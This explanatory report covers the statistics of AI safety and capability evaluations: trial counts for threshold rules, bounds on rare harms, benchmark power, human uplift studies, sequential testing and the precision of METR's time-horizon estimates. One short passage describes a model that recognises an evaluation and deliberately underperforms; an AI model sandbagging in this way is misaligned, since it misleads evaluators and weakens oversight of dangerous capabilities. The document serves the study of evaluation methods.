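Kaur calculates how often a fixed set of prompts could still produce harm after a set of trials has produced none. That calculation does not limit what a better testing method would bring out, which is the concern behind Barnett and Thiergart's objection.

The difference matters when a company decides whether to rule a capability in, by concluding that a model has it, or rule it out, by concluding that the model does not. If the threshold is whether a model can do something at all, one verified success is enough to rule it in. If the threshold is a rate, such as the company's 50%, ruling in also takes a sample, which is why the model would have to pass 15 of the 20 tasks. Ruling out always takes more evidence. The company must run enough trials for the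 upper bound to fall below the threshold, and it must also have grounds to think that nobody else could get much better performance from the model.

Companies have found it hard to rule out dangerous capabilities. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that the field's current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

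Evaluators can still make a model's failure at a dangerous task more informative. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes briefly training the model further on that task to see whether a hidden skill emerges quickly. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people can supply training examples, which they cannot do for attacks nobody has thought of. The two accept that evaluators could, in principle, rule out misuse by a particular class of attacker if the evaluators were better than those attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They think this is feasible for amateurs but perhaps not for states.

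Kaur suggests that evaluators measure how good they are by running their whole procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and recording how often they find it. For example, if a red team finds the capability in 90% of attempts on dangerous models and reports it in 10% of attempts on safe ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 trials with no harmful result to shift the odds as much between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. Each attempt by the red team is a whole campaign started afresh, so a hundred prompts that build on one another count as one attempt.

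However, the reference model has to behave like the model under test. A model that recognises an evaluation and deliberately performs badly will fail more often than the reference model did, so its failures are weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

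## How many trials would a threshold rule need?

With 20 tasks, the hypothetical company's 50% rule clears a model with a true success rate of 60% about one time in eight. The number of tasks needed to make this error acceptably rare depends on four choices: the threshold, the smallest excess over it that the rule must detect, and the tolerated rates of false clearance and false alarm.

The company still has to make the second choice, how large an excess matters, because the rule cannot reliably catch every excess. A model at 50.1% has crossed the threshold, but telling it apart from one at 49.9%, with a 5% chance of error each way, would take about 676,000 independent trials. Once the company has chosen the size of excess that matters, the chance of catching an excess of that size is the power of the test, so a 5% rate of false clearance means 95% power.

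### Rates near 50%

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page written for factories that monitor their share of defective products, gives a formula that works equally well for models and tasks:

N = ( (z_a √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_c √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

Here p₀ is the threshold and p₁ is the lowest success rate the rule must catch. z_a and z_c come from the bell curve and depend on the tolerated rates of false alarm and false clearance, respectively. A tolerated rate of 10% gives a value of 1.28, 5% gives 1.645 and 1% gives 2.33.

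A rule with a 50% threshold needs N = 266 trials to detect a true rate of 60% with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The table shows how N changes with other choices of these values.

| Rate to catch | 10% error each way | 5% error each way | 1% error each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38 | 63 | 125 |
| 60% | 161 | 266 | 531 |
| 55% | 654 | 1,077 | 2,154 |

Halving the gap between the threshold and the rate to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, because that number is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared. Stricter error rates add fewer tasks, and cutting both from 10% to 1% multiplies the number by a little over three. The two rates can also differ. A company more worried about false clearance could accept a 1% chance of it and a 10% chance of a false alarm, which would take about 317 tasks for a model at 60%.

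With only 20 tasks and 5% error each way, the lowest rate that the company could reliably tell from 50% is about 82%.

The formula assumes a bell curve, so it slightly understates the number of tasks needed. NIST describes a correction that adds one divided by the gap, which raises 266 to 276 and 1,077 to 1,097. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which is a larger problem. If repeated attempts at a task were as strongly correlated as Zhou, Wen and colleagues found for programming problems, the company would still have to write 198 tasks to match 266 independent ones, however often the model attempted each task.

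The company also has to move the cut-off. With 266 tasks, it would flag a model that passes 147 or more, or about 55%. A model with a true rate of 55% would go unflagged about half the time, and one at exactly 50% would go unflagged 95% of the time, even though the rule is supposed to cover both. To catch a model at 50% with 95% power, the company would still need 266 tasks, but it would have to flag any model that passes 120 or more, or 45%. It would then flag half of the models with a true rate of 45%, which have not crossed the threshold.

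Comparing two models takes more trials than comparing one model with a fixed threshold, because both measured success rates have sampling error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar systems, says that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each system, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. If 60% were a fixed threshold, about 180 trials of one system would be enough. A rule that exempts a model for being no more capable than its predecessor, as the EU Code of Practice does, therefore requires more trials than a rule with a fixed threshold.

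### Rare failures

For some harms, a rate of 50% would be absurdly permissive, and the rule has to establish that harmful output is rare. The calculation behind the rule of three, solved for n instead of p, gives the number of clean trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful output is below p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This requires 299 trials for a rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes about ten times as many trials.

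These trial counts limit only the risk of false clearance. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 299 trials and failing. Allowing one harmful output raises the requirement to 473 trials and reduces this model's chance of failing to 8%. Allowing two raises it to 628 trials. If a model with a 0.5% rate must also have a 95% chance of passing, the company needs about 3,100 trials, roughly ten times the original 299.

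Estimating a rare rate is harder than bounding it. The relative standard error of a count of k harmful outputs is about 1/√k, so a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires

1.96 / √k = 0.2, or k ≈ 96

At a rate of 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 96,000 trials to see 96 harmful outputs.

The harmful outputs correspond to the tail observations that limit the precision of a VaR estimate. Danielsson and Zhou wrote only about banks, but the same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. An evaluator who has run 3,000 trials and seen three harmful outputs knows the rate about as poorly as one who has run 300 and seen three.

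VaR is easier to estimate than a failure rate, because Danielsson and Zhou's formula divides the error in VaR by the tail index, while the error in a failure rate is not divided by anything comparable. At the average tail index for US stocks, the formula implies that estimating a 99% VaR to within 20% takes about nine tail observations, or 900 days of data (somewhat more in practice). Estimating a failure rate to the same precision takes 96 harmful outputs.

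### What a clean result can support

A bound shows only that a rate is probably below some level. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind, using a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. In Kaur's main example, a dangerous model produces harmful output on a share p of prompts and an acceptable model on half that share. For no harmful output in n prompts, the ratio is

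Λ = ( (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) )^n

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is dangerous by Λ gives the odds after it. With 520 clean prompts and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, so someone who started with even odds would end with a 7% probability that the model is dangerous. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

To reach a chosen target τ for this ratio, the evaluator needs

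n = ln τ / ln( (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) )

Kaur's sample sizes are below, alongside those needed to meet the simpler requirement that a dangerous model should produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

| What the clean result must achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false clearance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
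| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 520 prompts of AdvBench are enough to shift the odds tenfold if the dangerous rate is 1%. If the rate is 0.01%, they shift the odds by less than a factor of two, and Kaur recommends that developers report only the upper bound of one in 174.

The figures depend on the rate considered acceptable. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the dangerous rate instead of half, a tenfold shift at p = 1% would take 255 prompts instead of 458. The calculation also treats the two rates as the only possibilities, so a low Λ favours 0.5% over 1% without showing that the true rate is 0.5%.

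Kaur sets a hypothetical ceiling of 100,000 independent prompts and finds that a clean result cannot halve the odds once the dangerous rate falls below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, but does not claim that any particular harm is that rare. The ceiling is an assumption about budgets, and an evaluator who could afford a million prompts would lower the limit to about one in 720,000.

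### Eight test suites

Safety reports often claim that a new model produces harmful output half as often as the old one. Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a halving from 1% to 0.5%, simulating 8,000 comparisons for each suite size.

The power to detect a halved harm rate ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%, and AdvBench had 22.6%. A developer that had halved its model's harm rate would fail to show it with AdvBench more than three times out of four. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. For a more common harm, with a rate of 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

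Kaur separates comparing two models from certifying one. A suite can be too small for the comparison but still large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate in a single model. A model that fails 1% of the time has a less than 5% chance of passing all of 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

The audit is mainly a sample-size calculation. Kaur assumed the harm rates and used only the number of prompts in each suite. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages show what a harm test of each size could detect, not which suite is better.

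The number of trials in an evaluation can also be unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave results for 328 prompts, four of which led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is what matters to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the report. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

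### From the cost of errors to a sample size

The tolerated error rates in these calculations have so far been conventional figures such as 5%. Kaur derives the target from what each mistake costs. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O the odds of danger before the test. Releasing the model minimises the expected cost if the odds after the test are no more than 1/L, so a clean result must achieve

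τ = 1 / (L × O)

A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a delay needs τ = 0.01. According to the table, this requires 915 clean prompts if the dangerous rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Giving more weight to the harm from a dangerous release adds fewer prompts than testing for rarer harms. At a 1% rate, treating a dangerous release as 1,000 times as bad as a delay raises the requirement from 915 to 1,372 prompts, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of L. A regulator and a developer who disagree by a factor of ten about how much worse a dangerous release is than a delay may therefore still agree on a feasible test.

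They are less likely to agree about O. A developer who is already 99% sure that its model is acceptable starts with odds of 1 to 99. With L = 100, the formula requires two prompts. The method is sound for a decision-maker with honest beliefs, but a rule that used it would have to fix the starting odds for everyone.

### Better attacks instead of more prompts

Evaluators can also get more evidence from each trial by using a skilled red team, which searches for ways to make a model misbehave. If the team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, as in Kaur's example, two independent failed campaigns cut the odds of danger by a factor of 81, and three by a factor of 729. With a list of prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%, evaluators need 458 clean trials to cut those odds by a factor of only ten.

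The gap between the two success rates matters more than the success rate against dangerous models. Suppose another team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns by this team cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of about 7.6, which is less than one failed campaign by the first team does. Readers can't tell these teams apart when developers publish only an attack success rate.

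Kaur invented these rates for illustration. Repeating campaigns also increases the false alarm rate. If the company flagged a model whenever any of three campaigns succeeded, even the first team would flag 27% of acceptable models.

Kaur's sample sizes all assume that trials are roughly independent and that the test prompts resemble the ones that matter. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Ordinary queries are not attacks, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. If the benchmarks represent them badly, adding more prompts of the same kind would not help.

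### Comparisons between groups of people

In an uplift trial, the sample consists of people, some of whom use the model while others do not. The number needed in each group is

n = ( (z √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_c √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁) )²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and p̄ is their average. For a test at the usual 5% significance level that looks for a difference in either direction, z is 1.96. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power (z_c = 0.84) takes about 435 people per group, or 870 in total. A doubling of the number of people who can complete a dangerous task sounds like a large effect, but among 100 people it is a difference of only five successes.

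Many studies have been far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists earlier studies with 8, 30 and 57 participants.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous uplift is worse than raising a false alarm, so studies should have at least 95% power, at a 5% significance level, to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a study would then need 719 people per group instead of 435.

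Their example of a concerning effect is much larger, though. They measure uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, and suggest a ratio of 5. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% unaided to 25% with the model takes about 80 people per group, but detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 470. The same ratio therefore takes more people to detect when the task is harder.

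When nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest scrutiny. But a small control group cannot establish that nobody can do the task unaided. If none of 30 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. Small studies also often miss real effects, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant uplift check whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

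*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead prioritizes avoiding false positives, which can set bad precedents in a young field. It recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. A trial with 435 people per group, designed for 80% power at the 5% level, has only about 50% power at the 0.5% level. Restoring 80% power takes about 738 people per group, and meeting both proposals takes nearly 1,100.

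The approach of Vaccaro and colleagues better suits a rule meant to prevent dangerous releases, since a strict significance level makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass. However, their error rates only partly follow their argument, because they still accept a higher chance of missing the effect (5%) than of wrongly finding an increase (2.5%).

The guidelines also advise researchers who lack earlier results to plan for group averages that differ by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size at the 0.5% significance level with 80% power takes about 170 to 300 people per group. Testing whether uplift differs between novices and experts, for example, takes about four times as many.

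*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes a descriptive study instead of a formal test. It suggests at least 100 people in the group with the model as a starting point for detecting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case, by the formula for rare failures, and 299 people are needed for a 95% chance.

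### Stopping early

Evaluators can often save trials by checking results as they arrive, provided they set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose the company tests whether a model's success rate is 50% or 60%. It starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each pass and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each fail. The company flags the model if the ratio reaches 19, clears it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues testing. These limits correspond to tolerated error rates of 5%, since 0.95/0.05 = 19.

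This procedure, called the sequential probability ratio test, takes roughly 130 tasks on average for a model with a success rate of 50% or 60%, compared with 266 for the fixed test with the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer tasks on average at those two success rates.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for an idealised version in which evidence accumulates continuously. When the two error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75%. It is 51% when both rates are 5% and 58% when both are 1%. When the rates are unequal, the saving has no guaranteed minimum. If the company tolerates 1% false clearances and 10% false alarms, it needs about 110 tasks on average to flag a model at 60% and 187 to clear one at 50%, compared with 317 for the fixed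 test.

A model whose true rate lies between the two rates takes more tasks to test, because its results don't clearly favor either one. At a true rate of 55%, the test with limits of 19 and 1/19 takes more than 210 tasks on average, and more than a quarter of runs go beyond 266. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* points out that the average for such a model can even exceed the size of the fixed test. With error rates of 0.1% in this example, the average is about 1,170 tasks, while the fixed test takes 936. The company would therefore have to prepare more tasks than it expects to use, or set a maximum.

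Adding trials after a bad result raises the error rate unless the test was designed to allow it. Suppose a company sees one harmful output in 299 prompts, recalls that the rule for 473 prompts allows one, and runs another 174 hoping to see no more. A company that always extended its test this way would clear a model with a 1% harm rate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an evaluator who keeps testing and applies an ordinary significance test after every result is certain to get a false positive eventually.

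Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, measured how many questions early stopping saves, using real results from 206 models that process images and text. They checked each model's score after every batch of questions, with a stricter cut-off to allow for the repeated checks. Estimating a score to within 2.5 points took 20% of the 14,400 questions. They also tried a threshold rule that discarded models scoring below 60 points and tested the others until their scores were known to within 2 points. This took 30% of the questions on average, compared with 50% without the threshold.

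The savings were again small in close cases. Pairs of models less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, while pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, likewise concludes that the savings depend on how hard the decision is. For robots, where each trial is slow, *Physical AI* cites a sequential method that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%.

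Zhou, Vossler and colleagues go further and let an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results. The auditor in effect bets that the model will do badly on certain kinds of input. If the model meets the required standard on every sizeable group of inputs, no betting strategy makes money on average, so an auditor who turns $1 into $20 has evidence at the 5% level that the model misses the standard on at least one group. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

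Such an audit looks for a weak spot rather than estimating an average success rate, so it suits a worst-case rule better than the company's 50% rule. Passing it shows that the model is robust only if the auditor would have found a failing group if one existed.

### What the trials cost

The cost of a trial depends mostly on how much work people have to do. A program can send a short prompt to a model and score the answer, so thousands of trials are practical. Agent tasks such as the company's hacking tests need more preparation. If one expert took two days to write and check each task, 266 tasks would take about two years and 1,077 would take more than eight. Expert grading adds to the cost of every attempt. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note that developers who build test sets by hand often stop at 10 to 50 cases.

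Trials with people are the most expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, acknowledges that evaluators may have to run smaller uplift studies than they would like because of cost and logistics. Vaccaro and colleagues say that such studies can take months, and that newer models are available by the time they finish. They suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and repeating the human trial when the prediction crosses a set level. This would reduce the number of later trials, but the accuracy of the predictions would be limited by the quality of the human studies they are based on.

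The feasibility column below assumes that programs score short prompts automatically and that experts write agent tasks by hand.

| Question | Required number | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Is a success rate 60% or only 50%? (5% error each way) | 266 tasks, or about 130 on average with early stopping | Feasible, but a major effort for agent tasks |
| Is a success rate 55% or only 50%? (5% error each way) | 1,077 tasks | Easy for short questions, rarely practical for agent tasks |
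| Do two models differ, at 60% and 70%? (80% power) | 356 trials each | Feasible, but a major effort for agent tasks |
| Is a failure rate below 1%? (95% confidence) | 299 trials with no failure, or 473 with at most one | Feasible with existing prompt sets |
| Is a failure rate below 0.1%? (95% confidence) | 2,995 trials with no failure | Feasible, but larger than any of the eight suites |
| Is a failure rate below 0.01%? (95% confidence) | 29,956 trials with no failure | Only with automatic scoring and enough varied prompts |
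| What is a failure rate of about 0.1%, to within 20%? | About 96,000 trials | At the edge of a 100,000-prompt budget |
| Has a failure rate halved from 1%? (80% power) | 3,679 trials for each model | Feasible with automatic scoring |
| Does a model raise people's success rate from 5% to 10%? | 435 people per group for 80% power, 719 for 95% | Very difficult for laboratory work |
| Does a model raise people's success rate from 5% to 25%? (95% power) | 80 people per group | Feasible, but expensive |

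## How precise are the evaluations now in use?

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR publishes the raw results, analysis code and confidence intervals, so outsiders can check how precise the measurement is. This is rarely possible for the tests that AI companies run themselves. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tends to give priority to models whose horizon informs an assessment of risk from AI autonomy.

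### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the full set ranges from tasks that take humans a few seconds to tasks that take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

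The model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. An analysis that METR published in spring 2026 gives eight attempts per task as typical, while its current procedure specifies six. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so the horizon is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Tasks of every length influence that point, so it is not a success rate on any particular set of tasks.

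Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points, plotted against the log of task length, has a slope of about 0.6. On this curve the model would pass 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

METR computes the interval with a bootstrap, the resampling method that Danielsson and Zhou applied to stock returns. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

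Drawing families first matters because attempts at one task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at a task therefore give METR little more information than one or two would, and a bootstrap that resampled only the attempts would produce much too narrow an interval.

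### An interval from 5 hours to 66

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The upper end of the interval is more than 12 times the lower end. If horizons double every four months, as they had been doing on METR's chart, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

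One reason is that the curve is shallow. With a slope of 0.6, a model that passes 60% of tasks of a given length instead of 50% has a horizon twice as long. An error of ten percentage points in the success rate, which is small for an evaluation, therefore doubles or halves the estimated horizon.

The other reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the intervals for recent models noticeably narrower. But 31 is still few, and hundreds of shorter tasks cannot make up for the shortage, because a strong model passes nearly all of them. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours depends entirely on the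 assumed shape of the curve.

The interval looks less strange when converted back into a success rate. If the slope is fixed at 0.6, horizons of 5.3 and 66 hours correspond to success rates of 38% and 73% on 12-hour tasks. The conversion is rough because the slope is uncertain too. The range of 35 percentage points is about what an evaluator would get from 31 independent tasks, compared with about 40 points for the hypothetical company with 20 hacking tasks.

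The estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, was no more precise. METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the main researchers behind the method wrote for METR that "we mean those error bars" and that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Historically the intervals extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but they grew as models approached the limit of the suite.

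In May 2026, METR added an early result for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of 40 hours (one working week) or more. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is well below that threshold, but the interval extends from less than one working day to at least 40 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard set lowers both results. This extra precision helps in ranking models but not in deciding whether one has reached a fixed threshold.

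### Choices that move the estimate

The bootstrap shows how much the horizon would vary with a different sample of tasks from the same source. It does not cover errors in the method, and METR's analysis from spring 2026 examined several of these. METR had just corrected a term in its fitting procedure that had made the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

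Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in the analysis and the most sensitive to such choices.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
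| Public tasks left out and corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a model that never fails a short task gets a shorter 50% horizon than the real Opus 4.6, even though it is the better model. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it can fit an occasional failure there only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A few such failures can therefore add hours to the 50% horizon. Without them the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls to nine hours while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

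METR tried a range of other curves, and for recent models the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. It also tested how well each method predicted results on task families not used to fit it. The method with one slope for all models predicted these results best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% below the published figure.

Leaving out the 34 tasks whose contents are public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. For most other models, the horizon changes by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference for Opus 4.6 comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one of them and Opus 4.6 always did. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at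 this kind of optimisation work, and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon.

The times that tasks take humans are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably overestimated on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length has been overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To judge by how much, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. With the standard curve, this reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40%. METR stresses that this result is very uncertain and says it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

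METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave its estimates inside the published intervals, and that task selection remains the largest source of uncertainty. Each choice in the table, taken alone, does leave the estimate inside the interval. But the last row, which combines two of them, is at the very bottom of the interval, and one variant of the curve gives 5 hours 9 minutes, just below it.

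Nguyen and Fithian found larger discrepancies for weaker models. They reanalysed the results of 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, whereas METR assumes that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. For AI models, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. Beyond that range, the relationship is close to METR's assumption. Their estimates predicted unseen results better than the standard approach on all 12 measures they used, and some of the estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

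These findings conflict less than they seem to. The discrepancies are concentrated among models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in the flat part of the relationship, while METR was mostly concerned with recent models whose intervals are wide enough to contain almost any estimate. A threshold in the flat region would still be a poor one, because a small gain in ability could move a model's horizon from three minutes to 30. The same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours would take a much larger gain. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will be free of such regions.

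### Why the trend is steadier than the estimates

ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

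METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lower them, so the published figures are not necessarily too high.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all human times by the same factor does not change the rate of growth. If METR has overestimated every time by a factor of two, a rise from one hour to 12 is really a rise from 30 minutes to six hours, which is still twelvefold over the same period. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would produce an error that grows with task length and so changes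 the rate. The public data cannot rule this out.

METR's researcher makes a similar point about the original study, which was meant to estimate the slope of the long-run trend, not the horizon of any one model. Even twofold errors have little effect on a slope measured over several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's data and finds that they match it equally well and agree about the past, but disagree strongly about the future. The steady past trend also has limited use for rules of the kind AI companies have adopted, because those rules apply to one AI model at a time. A regulator could use the trend to predict roughly when AI models will reach a certain level and prepare for that date, but not to determine whether the model a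 company wants to release next week has reached it.

### Longer tasks and higher reliability

METR addressed the shortage of long tasks on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

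Longer tasks address the main cause of the wide intervals, since a model with a horizon of a week can now fail some of them. But they are harder to time, because few professionals will spend several weeks on a task so that METR can record how long it took. METR already had fewer measured times for its longer tasks and relied more on estimates. The new suite probably reduces the error from having too few long tasks but increases the error from uncertain human times.

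Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on software tasks that a program can score is therefore weak evidence of how models would do on a week of open-ended research, and a tighter interval around it would not make that evidence stronger. Horizons also vary between fields, and in earlier work METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

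A success rate of 50% may also be the wrong standard. A company that delegates work where mistakes have serious consequences needs a model that almost never fails, and a regulator worried about what a model could do unsupervised may care about reliability too. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it has far too few tasks. Its researcher estimates that one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, nearly the same as the 299 trials without a failure needed to show that a failure rate is below 1%. If each band covered one doubling of task length, the range from one minute to about 16 hours would require ten bands and 3,000 tasks, 13 times the number METR had.

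To measure a 99% horizon, the tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero. The same share of broken tasks would hardly affect a 50% horizon.

### Laboratory studies with people

Uplift studies collect data more slowly than time-horizon evaluations. They get one result from each participant after weeks of work, while a program can run a thousand attempts in days to estimate a time horizon.

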